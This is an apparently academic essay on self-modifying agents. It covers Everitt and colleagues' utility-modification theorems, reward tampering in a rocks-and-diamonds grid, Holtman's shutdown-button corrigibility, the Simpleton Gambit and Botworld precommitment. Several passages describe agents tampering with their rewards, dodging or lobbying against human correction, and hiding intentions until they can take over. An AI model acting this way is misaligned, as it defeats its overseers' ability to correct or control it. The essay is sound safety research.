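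*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) assumes that rewards stop at shutdown. It argues that a very capable agent that can overwrite its own reward in memory would have to prevent people from switching it off, and would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over. The argument is informal, and the theorem about hedonistic agents doesn't establish it.

Philosophers also dispute whether dropping a goal is a mistake. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the common claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so helps to achieve them. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to its ends, because the goal is then no longer one of its ends.

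The realistic value function suggests the reply that the agent still uses $u_t$ when it decides whether to make the replacement, and under $u_t$ the replacement has value 0.5 while the alternative has value 5. This reply works only if rational choice means maximising expected future utility under the agent's current utility function, which the realistic value function assumes. Designers don't have to settle what counts as rational. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the expected utility it actually achieves under $u_1$, assuming that $u_1$ captures what the designers want. By that measure, optimal hedonistic and ignorant policies can do arbitrarily badly.

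### Reward functions as part of the world

In the model so far, a change of goal is instant and free. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the reward function a part of the world that the agent can reach only through ordinary actions. In their main example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

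$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The parameters start at $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks, which matches what the users want. Each parameter has its own square on the grid, and the parameter's sign flips when the agent stands there. One diamond and two rocks in the goal area give a reward of $-1$ per step at first, and $3$ per step once the agent has visited the rock parameter's square.

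Changing goals takes time in this model because the agent has to walk to the square. The same transition probabilities govern the reward parameters and the rest of the world, so an agent can fail to change its reward function or change it by accident. The model still assumes a form of modification-independence, since the parameters influence the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

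Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out which agents have a reason to tamper. In these graphs, arrows show how decisions, rewards and other variables influence each other. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable $X$ as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions through $X$ to a reward it is optimising. Such a path does not guarantee the incentive, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another.

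*MONA* (2025) restates the criterion as "if and only if" for diagrams with a single decision. This is compatible with the weaker reading, because the criterion concerns whether a diagram admits an incentive, which a particular environment with that diagram may still lack. The paper applies the criterion to a training method that scores each action only by rewards tied to its own step. The resulting diagram has no path from an action to later rewards, so it admits no incentive to control them.

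A standard reinforcement learning agent, which corresponds to the hedonistic agent, maximises the rewards it will actually receive. Its diagram contains the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, so its first action can raise its reward by changing the reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose that the agent should instead score all imagined futures with its current reward function, $\Theta_1$ at step 1, which its next action cannot affect. To do this, the agent must be able to compute rewards for states it hasn't visited, whereas a standard agent only receives rewards for the states it reaches.

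An agent that uses its current reward function can still be inconsistent over time. It might push rocks into the goal area until its reward function changes, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) takes this into account. It starts from the final decision and finds the best action for every possible state and reward function, then does the same for the decision before, and so on back to the present. Its diagram contains the path

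$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^{1},$$

where $S_3$ is the state of the grid at step 3 and $R_3^{1}$ is the reward for that state by the standard of step 1. A changed reward function would lead to different later actions, so this agent may have an incentive to protect the function it has. It corresponds to the realistic agent.

Like the ignorant agent, a TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions will serve its present reward function. No path in its planning diagram leads through $\Theta_2$ to a reward, so it has no incentive to change the reward function or to protect it.

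The 2016 paper treats this indifference as a defect that could lead an agent to damage itself, while the later paper treats it as a way to build agents that accept correction. In the 2016 model, only the agent can change its utility function, so there are no useful corrections to protect. In the later model, users may want to repair a badly chosen reward function, and a TI-considering agent may try to stop them. The 2016 paper already lists resistance to modification as the main risk of realistic agents.

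Indifference is still dangerous when the agent can change its goal by accident. Suppose the rock square lies on the shortest route to a diamond. A TI-ignoring agent walks across it because it plans as if it will go on avoiding rocks. At the next step, its reward function favours rocks, and it starts pushing them into the goal area. A TI-considering agent takes a detour if the expected damage outweighs the delay. Breaking ties in favour of the present goal would not stop the TI-ignoring agent from crossing, because it calculates that the harmful route is strictly better.

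The learning algorithm can affect which of these attitudes an agent ends up with. Q-learning's update uses the best next action in its table, while SARSA's uses the action the agent actually takes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may therefore be naturally TI-ignoring and SARSA naturally TI-considering. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study a related case where the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose, for example because a supervisor steps in. They find that some common algorithms eventually ignore such changes completely, while others avoid changes that lower their reward, to varying degrees.

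### A detachable goal and fixed beliefs

Both models treat the utility or reward function as a separate part that can change while the rest of the agent stays the same. In Definition 5, the 2016 utility-modification model, the successor is also immediately optimal for its new goal. This fits the chess program, whose utility function is a piece of code that a command can overwrite. It fits less well if the designers use a reward function only in training and deploy a network containing only the resulting policy. Such a network can change its goal only by changing its policy, and it has no new utility function to score the future with.

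In Definition 5, the agent cannot replace its belief $\rho$. Hibbard defends a similar restriction in his own model, arguing that an agent can't evaluate a more accurate prediction model by predicting the future, because it would have to use its existing model to make those predictions. It has to use its history instead, and the standard framework already includes learning from history.

He is right about the direction of the judgement, but an agent with a bad starting belief may then reject a good correction. Suppose the agent in the work example can also trade, and is certain that trading succeeds with probability 0.3 when the true figure is 0.8. A successor with the correct belief would trade. By the agent's present belief, working once and then handing over to this successor is worth $0.5 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.2$, which is less than the 5 it expects from working. The true value of the handover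 is $0.5 + 9 \times 0.8 = 7.7$. If the agent had some initial doubt about the 0.3 figure, it might try trading and correct its belief, but its certainty rules this out.

If the agent scored the future with its successor's beliefs, a new version of the hedonistic problem would arise. The agent could adopt the belief that working always succeeds, which would raise the value of working from 5 to 10 without changing its goal or behaviour.

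Everitt, Hutter and colleagues let the agent's belief change in one part of their paper, where the reward function takes the agent's internal belief state as its input. One predictive model might encode 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another might encode it as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then favour opposite behaviour under the two models, so an agent that replaces its predictive model must also adjust its reward function to keep its goal. A TI-considering agent of this kind may therefore have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, while a TI-ignoring one can avoid that incentive.

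*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides a self-modifying agent into five parts it could alter. The paper warns that an agent able to change what it can represent, how it updates or which edits it accepts could keep performing well in the short term while later corrections lose their effect. Definition 5 cannot represent such an agent, because under it every successor learns from new percepts exactly as its predecessor did.

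## Why does a perfect planner gain nothing from choosing its successor?

A realistic agent scores every option by its present utility function and foresees what each possible successor would do. It can install any named policy without penalty. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent gains nothing from this ability if its belief and utility function are modification-independent, which means that they depend on what the agent has done in the world but not on how it has changed itself. Some ordinary policy can then achieve, without any replacement, whatever the agent could achieve by replacing its policy.

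### Two ways to zigzag

Suppose a vacuum cleaner moves along a narrow corridor. On each step, it picks up dirt with probability 0.6 if it moves in the opposite direction from the step before, and picks up nothing if it moves in the same direction. The first step always counts as a change of direction, and each step that picks up dirt scores 1.

One robot has two programs on its disk. Program A returns (left, B) after every history and program B returns (right, A), so the robot replaces its program at every step. Another robot runs program Z, which turns left first, then turns the opposite way from the last command in the history, and always returns itself as the next program. Both robots turn left, right, left, right for as long as they run. With a discount factor of 0.9, each robot's expected total score is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$.

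Everitt and colleagues turn this into a general construction. For any policy $\pi$, they define an associated world policy $\check\pi$, which maps world histories to world actions and uses no policy names. To find its output after a world history $\check h_{<t}$, we replay the agent. The initial policy gives the first action, which includes the name of the policy that acts at step 2. That policy receives the first action and percept and gives the second action, and so on. If the world actions in the replay match those in $\check h_{<t}$, we get the policy $\pi_t$ and the full history $h_{<t}$, whose policy names are uniquely determined because policies are deterministic. Then $\check\pi(\check h_{<t})$ is the world action in $\pi_t(h_{<t})$. If the replay departs from $\check h_{<t}$, the agent could never have produced that history, and $\check\pi$ may return any action.

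Lemma 19 states that $\pi$ and $\check\pi$ have the same value. The proof compares the probability of a world history under the self-modifying policy with its probability under the associated world policy:

$$\rho_{\text{re}}^{\pi}(\check h_{1:t}) = \rho_{\text{re}}^{\pi}(\check h_{<t}) \times [\pi_t \text{ takes } \check a_t] \times \rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)$$

$$\rho^{\check\pi}(\check h_{1:t}) = \rho^{\check\pi}(\check h_{<t}) \times [\check\pi \text{ takes } \check a_t] \times \rho(e_t \mid \check h_{<t}\,\check a_t)$$

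A bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Both products start at 1 for the empty history. Suppose they agree up to step $t-1$. If the history so far has probability 0, both products stay at 0. Otherwise the brackets agree because $\check\pi$ copies the world action of $\pi_t$, and the percept probabilities agree because the belief ignores modifications. So the two probabilities agree for histories of every length. The utility function ignores modifications too, so it gives each world history the same score in both cases, and the expected totals are equal:

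$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(\pi(\epsilon)\big) = Q^{\check\pi}\big(\check\pi(\epsilon)\big).$$

The same comparison works if we start from any later history.

This result depends on modification-independence, which combines several assumptions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues separate them in a later paper, where the agent can change its reward function. The reward function must not affect the world directly or carry information about how the world will change. Otherwise, the percept probabilities in the proof could differ. The reward function must also evaluate states of the world, not later reward functions, or the scores could differ.

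Self-modification is therefore redundant in this model, because an agent that can start with any policy loses no value if it can't replace that policy later. A robot with room only for very simple programs might still need both A and B, since each is simpler than Z, which has to read the history. The model leaves out this limit: it has no term for program size, and its planner can pick any function from histories to actions.

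### The best policy can stay in place

An agent that can choose among infinitely many names might have no best policy, so Everitt and colleagues start from the standard model, which has finitely many actions and percepts.

In that model a best policy exists because the distant future counts for little. If $\gamma = 0.9$, two policies that act alike for the first 100 steps differ in value by less than 0.0003. Some sequence of policies has values that approach the highest possible value. There are finitely many ways to act at the first step, so infinitely many policies in the sequence agree there. Infinitely many of those also agree on how to act at the second step, and so on. These shared choices define a policy. For any number of steps, it acts like policies in the sequence whose values are arbitrarily close to the maximum, so its value must be the maximum. Everitt and colleagues take this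 result from Lattimore and Hutter.

Let $\check\pi^*$ be the best world policy. The self-modifying agent can take the same world actions as $\check\pi^*$ and keep its current policy at every step. No other policy does better, because each has the same value as its associated world policy, and no world policy has a higher value than $\check\pi^*$. Theorem 20 gives this result for agents that choose utility functions, which need no names.

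If the agent chooses policies by name, the best policy may not have a name. Suppose the corridor robot's disk holds only R, which turns right forever and names itself as its successor, and L, which does the same to the left. A starting program without a name can turn left once and then hand over to R. It can expect dirt only at the first two steps, for a total of $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 1.14$, while Z would earn 6.

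By Theorem 21, one can always add a name, $p^*$, for the best policy. Adding it also creates new policies, such as those that hand over to $p^*$ at step 7, but by Lemma 19 none of them is better than the policy $p^*$ names, so no further name is needed. This is because world policies take no names as input, so adding a name doesn't change the set of world policies, and $\check\pi^*$ is still the best of them.

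### Why every adopted successor acts well

So far we know that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but other optimal policies might modify themselves and do harm. Theorem 16 excludes this. It assumes that the initial policy $\pi_1$ has a name $p_1$ and is optimal for the realistic value function after every history. Then for every step $t$ and every sequence of percepts, along the history that the agent's own actions produce,

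$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h_{<t}\,\pi_t(h_{<t})\big) = Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h_{<t}\,\pi_1(h_{<t})\big).$$

The current policy takes either the same action the initial policy would have taken or one that is equally good by the original utility function.

The proof goes one step at a time. The initial policy takes a best first action by assumption. Suppose that $\pi_t$ also takes a best action, $(\check a_t, p_{t+1})$, but that its successor $\pi_{t+1}$ would take an inferior action after some percept $e'$. The agent had another option, which was to take the same world action $\check a_t$ and name $p_1$. After every percept, $\pi_1$ would do at least as well as $\pi_{t+1}$, and after $e'$ it would do strictly better. The agent gives $e'$ a positive probability, so the average over percepts is strictly higher too:

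$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h_{<t}(\check a_t, p_{t+1})\big) < Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h_{<t}(\check a_t, p_1)\big).$$

But then $\pi_t$ did not take a best action, which contradicts the assumption. So $\pi_{t+1}$ takes a best action after every percept, and the same argument applies to the next step.

The two histories being compared contain different names, $p_{t+1}$ in one and $p_1$ in the other. The comparison is valid only if the best achievable value is the same after both. This equality again follows from the equivalence with the standard model.

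The agent that can work or rest expects 5 in total if it always works. Suppose it can instead work now and hand over to D, a program that works forever unless a warning light came on during the first step, in which case it rests forever. The agent believes the light comes on with probability 0.001, whether or not the work succeeds. Handing over to D then lowers the expected total by $0.9 \times 0.001 \times 5 = 0.0045$, to 4.9955. An exact maximiser refuses D because of this tiny difference.

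An agent that tolerates losses of up to 0.01 might accept D, and it would then lose all its later earnings if the light came on. Theorem 16 therefore requires an exactly optimal initial policy, and Tětek and colleagues show that its guarantee does not hold for nearly optimal agents.

They also give a shorter proof for the exact case. Suppose that the policy in charge at step $t$ does worse than the initial policy $\pi_1$ by $\delta$ on average. Discounted to the first step, this shortfall is $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, so the initial choice was at least that far below the best. A perfect planner's initial choice is optimal, so $\delta = 0$. Since no successor can do better than $\pi_1$, the two must perform equally well with probability 1.

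Tětek and colleagues add that the result can be proved only with probability 1, and that Everitt and colleagues were wrong to claim it for every sequence of percepts. But both papers define a belief as a distribution that gives every percept a positive probability, so every finite sequence of percepts also has positive probability, and a result that holds with probability 1 holds for each of them. The objection applies to an agent that rules some percepts out. If the agent in the example were certain that the light could not come on, D would be worth exactly 5, and the agent might install D and then see the light. One of Tětek and colleagues' constructions contains percepts with zero probability, so they may have had this case in mind.

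Requiring the agent to give every percept some probability is much weaker than requiring it to give every percept the correct probability. If the agent's belief is badly wrong, Theorem 16 still guarantees that its successors choose optimally according to that belief. They may perform poorly in the real environment, as would the initial policy.

Errors about the successor itself do more damage. If the agent mistakenly believed that D always works, it would value D at 5 and have no reason to refuse it.

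### Bad behaviour that never comes up

Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem holds only for the actions the agent actually takes, so a successor can behave badly after histories that will never occur.

Suppose the corridor robot starts with Z and can hand over to another program, E. E zigzags like Z unless the history contains the command "tip out the bag", in which case it drives down the stairs. Neither Z nor E ever gives that command, so handing over to E is worth 6, the same as keeping Z, and an optimal agent may do either.

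The warning light was different because the environment controls it. The light can come on, however unlikely that is, so the agent accounts for the utility it would lose by responding badly. A history with a tipped-out bag would require an action that the agent never takes, so it has no weight in the agent's calculation.

In the model this makes no difference, since the robot always does what its policy specifies. On a real robot, a faulty wire might trigger the command to tip out the bag, and the log might record that command. Z would carry on cleaning, because an optimal initial policy has a good response to every history, including those it would never bring about. E would head for the stairs instead. So an optimal agent can replace a policy that handles accidents with one that doesn't, and the change would still count as safe under Theorem 16.

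### Hibbard's result and the tie-breaking rule

Proposition 4 in Hibbard's earlier paper states that his agent $\pi^*$, which changes its policy only for a strict gain, never modifies itself. The proof is also by contradiction. Suppose that after some history $\pi^*$ takes action $a'$ and switches to another policy $\pi'$. By the strict-gain rule, $\pi'$ must be worth more than $\pi^*$ after that action. The value after an action is an average over observations, so $\pi'$ must be worth more after at least one observation. After that observation, $\pi'$ must pick a more valuable pair of action and successor than $\pi^*$ does. This is impossible, because $\pi^*$ by definition picks the most valuable pair available.

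Everitt and colleagues read the proposition as showing that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which makes it comparable to their Theorem 20. Their Theorem 16 applies to all optimal policies, however they break ties. They consider this more relevant to safety because a designer wants to know that no optimal agent can go wrong, which the existence of one well-behaved optimal agent doesn't guarantee.

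They also observe that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents, because the tie-breaking rule makes them keep their present policy when they are indifferent. We therefore can't infer from the proposition whether an agent stays the same because it foresees the consequences of a change or because its designer told it not to change when indifferent.

Still, the tie-breaking rule gives Hibbard's agent a protection that Theorem 16 does not guarantee. His agent would never replace Z with E, because the two are tied. It keeps a policy that chooses well after every history, so it would respond well even after an accident that its own plans ruled out. Designers would have good reason to add such a rule to a realistic agent if they could.

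### Is foresight necessary?

In the abstract of their 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues claim that self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the value function anticipates the consequences of modifications and evaluates the future by the current utility function. Theorem 16 supports the "if" half under its assumptions. They acknowledge that this half is close to true by definition, because a realistic agent maximises the same quantity they use to measure performance. The theorem also shows that the quality of the agent's choices does not decline later, whatever percepts the agent receives.

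The "only if" claim has weaker support. The paper's other theorems show that optimal hedonistic and ignorant agents can perform badly, not that they must. An ignorant agent with Hibbard's tie-breaking rule keeps its policy, so it does no harm by self-modification. A hedonistic agent gains nothing from a new utility function if it already expects a perfect score at every step. A utility function that penalized every modification would also give an ignorant agent reason not to modify itself, though it would violate the assumption of modification-independence.

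A more defensible claim is that, of the paper's three value functions, only the realistic one makes every optimal policy safe without a penalty or a tie-breaking rule. The paper's conclusion is more careful than its abstract because it lists the three results separately, but its claim that a realistic agent "will not self-modify" is still slightly too strong. Such an agent can change its policy at every step, as the robot with programs A and B does, provided that no change makes it do worse by its original goal.

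### Correction, value learning and exploration

Theorem 16 defines a good successor as one that serves the original utility function $u_1$. If the designers chose $u_1$ badly, the successors will serve it just as faithfully. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent will resist when the designers try to change its utility function. Their formal model doesn't cover this case, because only the agent can make changes in it. The reasoning still applies, since a successor with a different goal would usually score lower on $u_1$.

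Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, in which the reward function wrongly favours rocks at first but switches to diamonds if the agent passes the user's square. A TI-considering agent foresees that the switch would change its later behaviour, so it walks around the user and collects rocks. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

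*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) looks for an agent that keeps its utility function and still accepts correction. In its example, an agent runs a factory that makes ten cars per step. Each petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol car production, and loses 2 afterwards. Each electric car always earns 1. Pressing the button cuts the agent's best income from 20 per step to 10, so in Holtman's simulations the agent gives up one car per step to lobby for the button to be pressed later.

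If electric cars earn 2 after the press, the income stays at 20 and the lobbying stops. If they earn 2.5, the agent lobbies for an earlier press. Designers would have to find the exact balance before starting the agent, so Holtman makes the agent calculate the compensation itself when people press the button. He credits this idea to Stuart Armstrong. He proves that the design works in a large class of environments without hostile forces.

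Holtman notes that the 2016 results on utility preservation also apply to his agents. They can preserve their utility function and still respond to the button, because that response is part of the function. This approach helps only with corrections that the designers provided for in advance. Holtman also reports an agent from his later work that meets all the formal conditions he considers but is still less open to correction than one would like.

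Value learning raises a similar problem. Suppose a robot vacuum can clean either the hallway or the kitchen at each of ten steps, and its owner will announce after the first step which room matters. The robot assigns probability 0.6 to the hallway. Its designers could implement learning as a change of utility function, so that the robot starts with one that gives 1 for cleaning the hallway and 0 for the kitchen, then adopts the owner's choice. Under the starting function, a successor that listens to the owner is worth $1 + 9 \times 0.6 = 6.4$ and one that ignores the announcement is worth 10, so a realistic agent would install the one that ignores it.

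Now suppose the utility function never changes and gives 1 for cleaning whichever room the owner prefers. Listening is then worth $0.6 + 9 \times 1 = 9.6$ and ignoring the owner is worth 6, so the robot listens. The odds and the owner are the same in both designs, and the result depends on whether the designers treat the announcement as a new goal or as evidence about a fixed one.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse agents of the second design, which treat feedback as evidence about what the user wants. These agents have no incentive to distort the feedback, but they may seek more of it, even by interrogating the user by force. The designers must specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes, because the agent never observes the rewards it is trying to earn. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

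Everitt and colleagues' last caveat concerns exploration. An agent that maximises expected utility may explore too little to discover that its belief is wrong, so designers often make it act at random now and then. Suppose the working agent chooses at random between working and resting on 10 per cent of its steps. It then rests 5 per cent of the time, and its expected total falls from 5 to 4.75. Given its belief, the agent expects a higher total from a successor without the random actions, so a realistic agent may install one, even if those actions would eventually have shown that the belief was wrong.

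## When does the choice of successor make a difference?

Everitt and colleagues show that a perfect planner gains nothing from choosing its successor, and that any successor it chooses acts as well as the planner would have. Both results hold only if the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its program. The second also requires that the agent always take the best option, however small its advantage. If either condition fails, the choice of successor can determine nearly all the utility the agent gets.

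### A driver who reads the code

Suppose an agent has run out of fuel in the desert and a driver stops. A ride to town is worth 10 to the agent. The driver wants 1 in return, but the agent can pay only after they arrive. Before deciding, the driver reads the agent's program and works out whether it will pay.

The agent runs a program K that picks the best action at every step. Once in town, K would not pay, because it would already have had the ride and paying would cost 1 and bring nothing. The driver sees this in the code and leaves, so the agent gets 0. If the agent installs P, a program that always pays, before the driver looks, it gets the ride, pays and ends up with $10 - 1 = 9$.

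In both cases the agent takes the same world action, which is to wait at the roadside. The difference is in the probability of the ride:

$$\rho(\text{ride} \mid (\text{wait}, K)) = 0, \qquad \rho(\text{ride} \mid (\text{wait}, P)) = 1.$$

Modification-independence would force these two numbers to be equal, because the actions differ only in the name.

The example also shows where the proof of Theorem 16 breaks down. In town, K does better than P by 1, which is enough to justify naming K in that proof. But naming K changes the odds of the ride, and K never gets to town. Doing better after every percept therefore no longer makes K the better choice beforehand. The agent is right to install P, even though P will later make a mistake by the agent's own utility function.

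Better planning doesn't help, because any policy that takes the best action after every history refuses to pay in town. An agent with such a policy must hand over to another program if it wants the ride. An agent that had run P from the start would get its 9 without changing anything. The agent has to modify itself only because it started with a program that reconsiders its options at every step, and the driver can see this.

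Installing P can be the better choice even if the driver is bad at recognising non-payers. Suppose the driver recognises a non-payer with probability $d$ and never mistakes a payer for one. Keeping K is then worth $10(1-d)$ and installing P is still worth 9, so P is better when $d$ exceeds 0.1.

If the driver asked for 9.50, the agent would still install a program that pays 9.50, since half a point is better than nothing. A program that pays anyone who asks could also lose a lot in a town where many people can read its code. A more careful successor pays this driver once and names K again in the same action.

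### The Simpleton Gambit

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies an agent closely modelled on AIXI that can modify its own code. The environment can read that code but not change it. Because the environment is computable and the agent is not, the environment can't run the agent to predict its actions. It can still check whether the agent's code matches a given text, because even an uncomputable agent has a finite definition.

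The paper appeared in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). Its introduction presents the central problem as a personal choice. A Nobel Prize winner whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal for ever, whichever you like. But the operation will also make you as intelligent as a stone, and it has a small chance of going wrong. The paper calls this offer the Simpleton Gambit. It answers such questions with "statements" and "arguments", explaining that proofs would need much more formalism and space.

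*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau, describes a "simpleton" program that returns the same action at every step and always selects itself as its successor, so an agent that becomes this program can never change back. This becomes a decision problem if the environment reads the agent's code at each step and delivers what the agent wants only while that code is the simpleton. An agent that merely imitated the simpleton's actions would then get nothing. Under modification-independence, the imitator would get exactly what the simpleton gets and could stop imitating it at any time.

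LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Simpleton Gambit* states that a utility-maximising agent would accept the offer because doing so brings more utility than anything else it could do. That is close to true by definition. But Orseau and Ring consider four agents with different goals, and the utility functions in the companion paper imply that each would give up its intelligence for something different.

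The reward-seeking agent adds up its rewards, each between 0 and 1, over a fixed number of future steps. Suppose it expects an average of 0.6 per step if it stays as it is, and the simpleton would receive 1 per step. If the operation fails with probability $p$ and leaves a stone that receives no reward, accepting gives an expected reward of $1 - p$ per step, so the agent accepts whenever $p$ is below 0.4.

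The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and a goal reached $n$ steps from now is worth $2^{-n}$. Reaching the goal by its own efforts in five steps would be worth 1/32. If the environment will bring about the goal one step after the operation, accepting is worth up to 1/2. The agent should accept even if the operation fails nine times out of ten, because a tenth of 1/2 is still more than 1/32 and the agent has no further use for its intelligence once it has reached the goal.

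The predictive agent scores 1 each time a prediction rule gets the next observation right. The rule is part of the utility function, so correct predictions still score after the agent becomes the simpleton. The agent should therefore accept the change if the environment would then send it the same observation forever, provided its present surroundings are harder to predict.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the hardest to persuade to become the simpleton, a program that always takes the same action. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$ at one distant step, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of all the environments that fit the history. It wants a history that rules out as many environments as possible, so a steady reward has no value to it. Suppose its own experiments produce an unpredictable bit at every second step, and each such bit halves the remaining weight. After ten steps the weight has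 fallen by a factor of 32. If the environment offered the simpleton an unpredictable bit at every step, the factor would be 1,024, and the agent should accept. The simpleton wouldn't understand the bits, but they would still count because $\rho(h)$ depends only on the history. The offer would have to include enough of them to make up for the experiments the simpleton can't run.

Each of these agents values its ability to choose only for what it can obtain by choosing. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by expected utility under the original function, and by that measure accepting a genuine offer is good performance. It is bad for a designer who introduced the reward as a stand-in for useful work, because a stone does no work. Ring and Orseau describe the earlier paper as introducing a notion of mortality here, since an agent can change its code so that it no longer optimises its utility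 function. The companion paper calls such agents "mortal".

The agent also has to be right about the offer. If it is mistaken, according to LessWrong, it ends up with a very low payoff and no way to improve it. It can't learn from experience, because it can accept only once. In the thought experiment, the reader trusts the scientist completely, which removes most of this difficulty. An agent that starts from a prior over all computable environments has no such trusted source, and whether it accepts depends heavily on how much weight the prior gives to environments where stones receive the promised payoff.

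### A trade in Botworld

The Precommitment game implements a bargain like the driver's in working code. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots carry goods and run on register machines, simple computers with numbered memory slots. One robot can inspect another's registers. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1, and a robot called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. After five steps, Rob's score is the value of everything that robots hold in the left cell.

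Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's only if it can see in advance that Rob will go through with the exchange. Rob's program may be enormous, so instead of simulating it, Omega checks that Rob's first eight registers contain a short, standard program that drops the cargo on the next turn and then waits. The remaining registers can hold anything, including a program that takes over again afterwards. A small program written to make this trade succeeds every time and brings home \$100.

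Now suppose Rob runs AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI, which considers only programs up to length $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps per decision. AIXItl writes its commands to a single output register and can't rewrite the registers that hold its own program, so it can't put the standard program where Omega wants to see it. Even with more computing power, repeated games and full knowledge of Omega's rules, AIXItl would never earn more than the \$1 it started with.

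Critics of this example have suggested, among other things, connecting AIXItl's output to its program registers. But the robot would then run AIXItl only until its first command took effect. After that it would run whatever program AIXItl happened to write, and the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply. An untrained agent would probably disable itself long before it learned what the registers do. The same would happen to any agent that starts without knowledge of its own hardware. The small program that wins the game has an advantage because its programmer already knew the rules.

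In a more promising repair, the robot saves a backup of its memory, runs AIXItl's output as a temporary program, and then restores the backup. For AIXItl, the temporary program is just another action, so it can learn by trial and error which programs Omega likes. The repair requires a programming language in which every program halts, and a backup that the temporary program can't access. It seems sound for this game, and it refutes the claim that no machine running AIXItl can rewrite its own code. But it relies on a designer who anticipated the problem and an Omega that doesn't object to the backup.

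Another objection attributes the failure to the agent's limited output channel. A robot with no command for "move right" can't win a game that requires moving right, however clever its program is, and humans can't rewrite their brains at will either. This is a fair defence of AIXItl's intelligence, but it also implies that the agent's code is an output that matters to others and that the standard design gives the agent no control over it.

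What AIXI could learn is also disputed. Its hypotheses include worlds in which its commands stop having any effect after a certain step and another computable program controls the robot from then on. These hypotheses come close to describing a handover to a successor, but they would be useful in planning only if they had substantial weight before the first handover, when the agent has no experience of one.

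These arguments are informal. Wyeth had found no solid formal proof of the widespread belief that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, so he and Hutter later examined it and found both positive and negative results. The Precommitment game is best read as one clear case where a program of bounded size beats AIXItl of any size, because the game rewards something AIXItl can't do.

Other players can learn about a program without reading it, so the problem isn't limited to Omega's demand for eight registers in a fixed order, which may look contrived. In a related game, Rob and Omega each get 2 if they cooperate. If Rob finds a way to exploit Omega's cooperation, which takes a great deal of computing, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1. Omega can't see Rob's code but can feel whether Rob's processor is heating up, and it defects whenever it is. AIXItl searches through a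 vast number of programs at every step, so its processor is always hot and it always gets 1, even if it never meant to exploit anyone. Rob could try computing hard in every round while mostly cooperating, so that Omega can't learn anything from the heat, but that works only if Omega then stops defecting whenever the processor heats up.

### An agent that settles for slightly less

All the agents so far plan perfectly. Tětek and colleagues restore the assumption that nobody responds to the agent's program and ask what happens if the agent makes small errors. They call an agent an $\epsilon$-optimizer if the value of its choice is never more than $\epsilon$ below the best value available:

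$$Q\big(h\,\pi(h)\big) \;\geq\; \sup_{\pi'} Q\big(h\,\pi'(h)\big) - \epsilon.$$

Without self-modification, an agent that meets this standard after every history never loses more than $\epsilon$, measured from any step onwards. If the agent can choose its successors, their Theorem 7 gives a much weaker guarantee. Compared with the initial policy, the policy in charge at step $t$ may lose, on average, up to

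$$\min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

This follows from discounting, which the short proof for perfect planners also uses. An agent that tolerates a loss of $\epsilon$ at its first choice also tolerates a loss of up to $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$. The other term caps the loss, since no agent can lose more than all the available utility.

With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the permitted loss grows by a factor of $1/0.9$ with each step. It passes 1 after 44 steps and reaches the cap of 10 after 66.

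Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to this limit. With these numbers, it is a robot that earns 1 for every step it works and nothing when it rests. Each of programs 1 to 66 works for one step and chooses the next program as its successor. Program 67 and all its successors rest. Discounted to the first step, the robot loses $10 \times 0.9^{66} \approx 0.0096$, which is within its tolerance.

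| Step | Loss the theorem permits | Loss in this chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0096 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 67 | 10 | 10 |

The robot makes one choice at the start, not a new mistake at each step. By its own estimate that choice loses almost nothing, because the loss is far in the future, but the loss gets closer with each step. If every program in the chain had to meet the 0.01 standard, the chain would fail at program 2, which loses 0.0106. But only program 1 has to meet it, and it does so after every history, because it has 66 good steps ahead of it whenever it is in charge.

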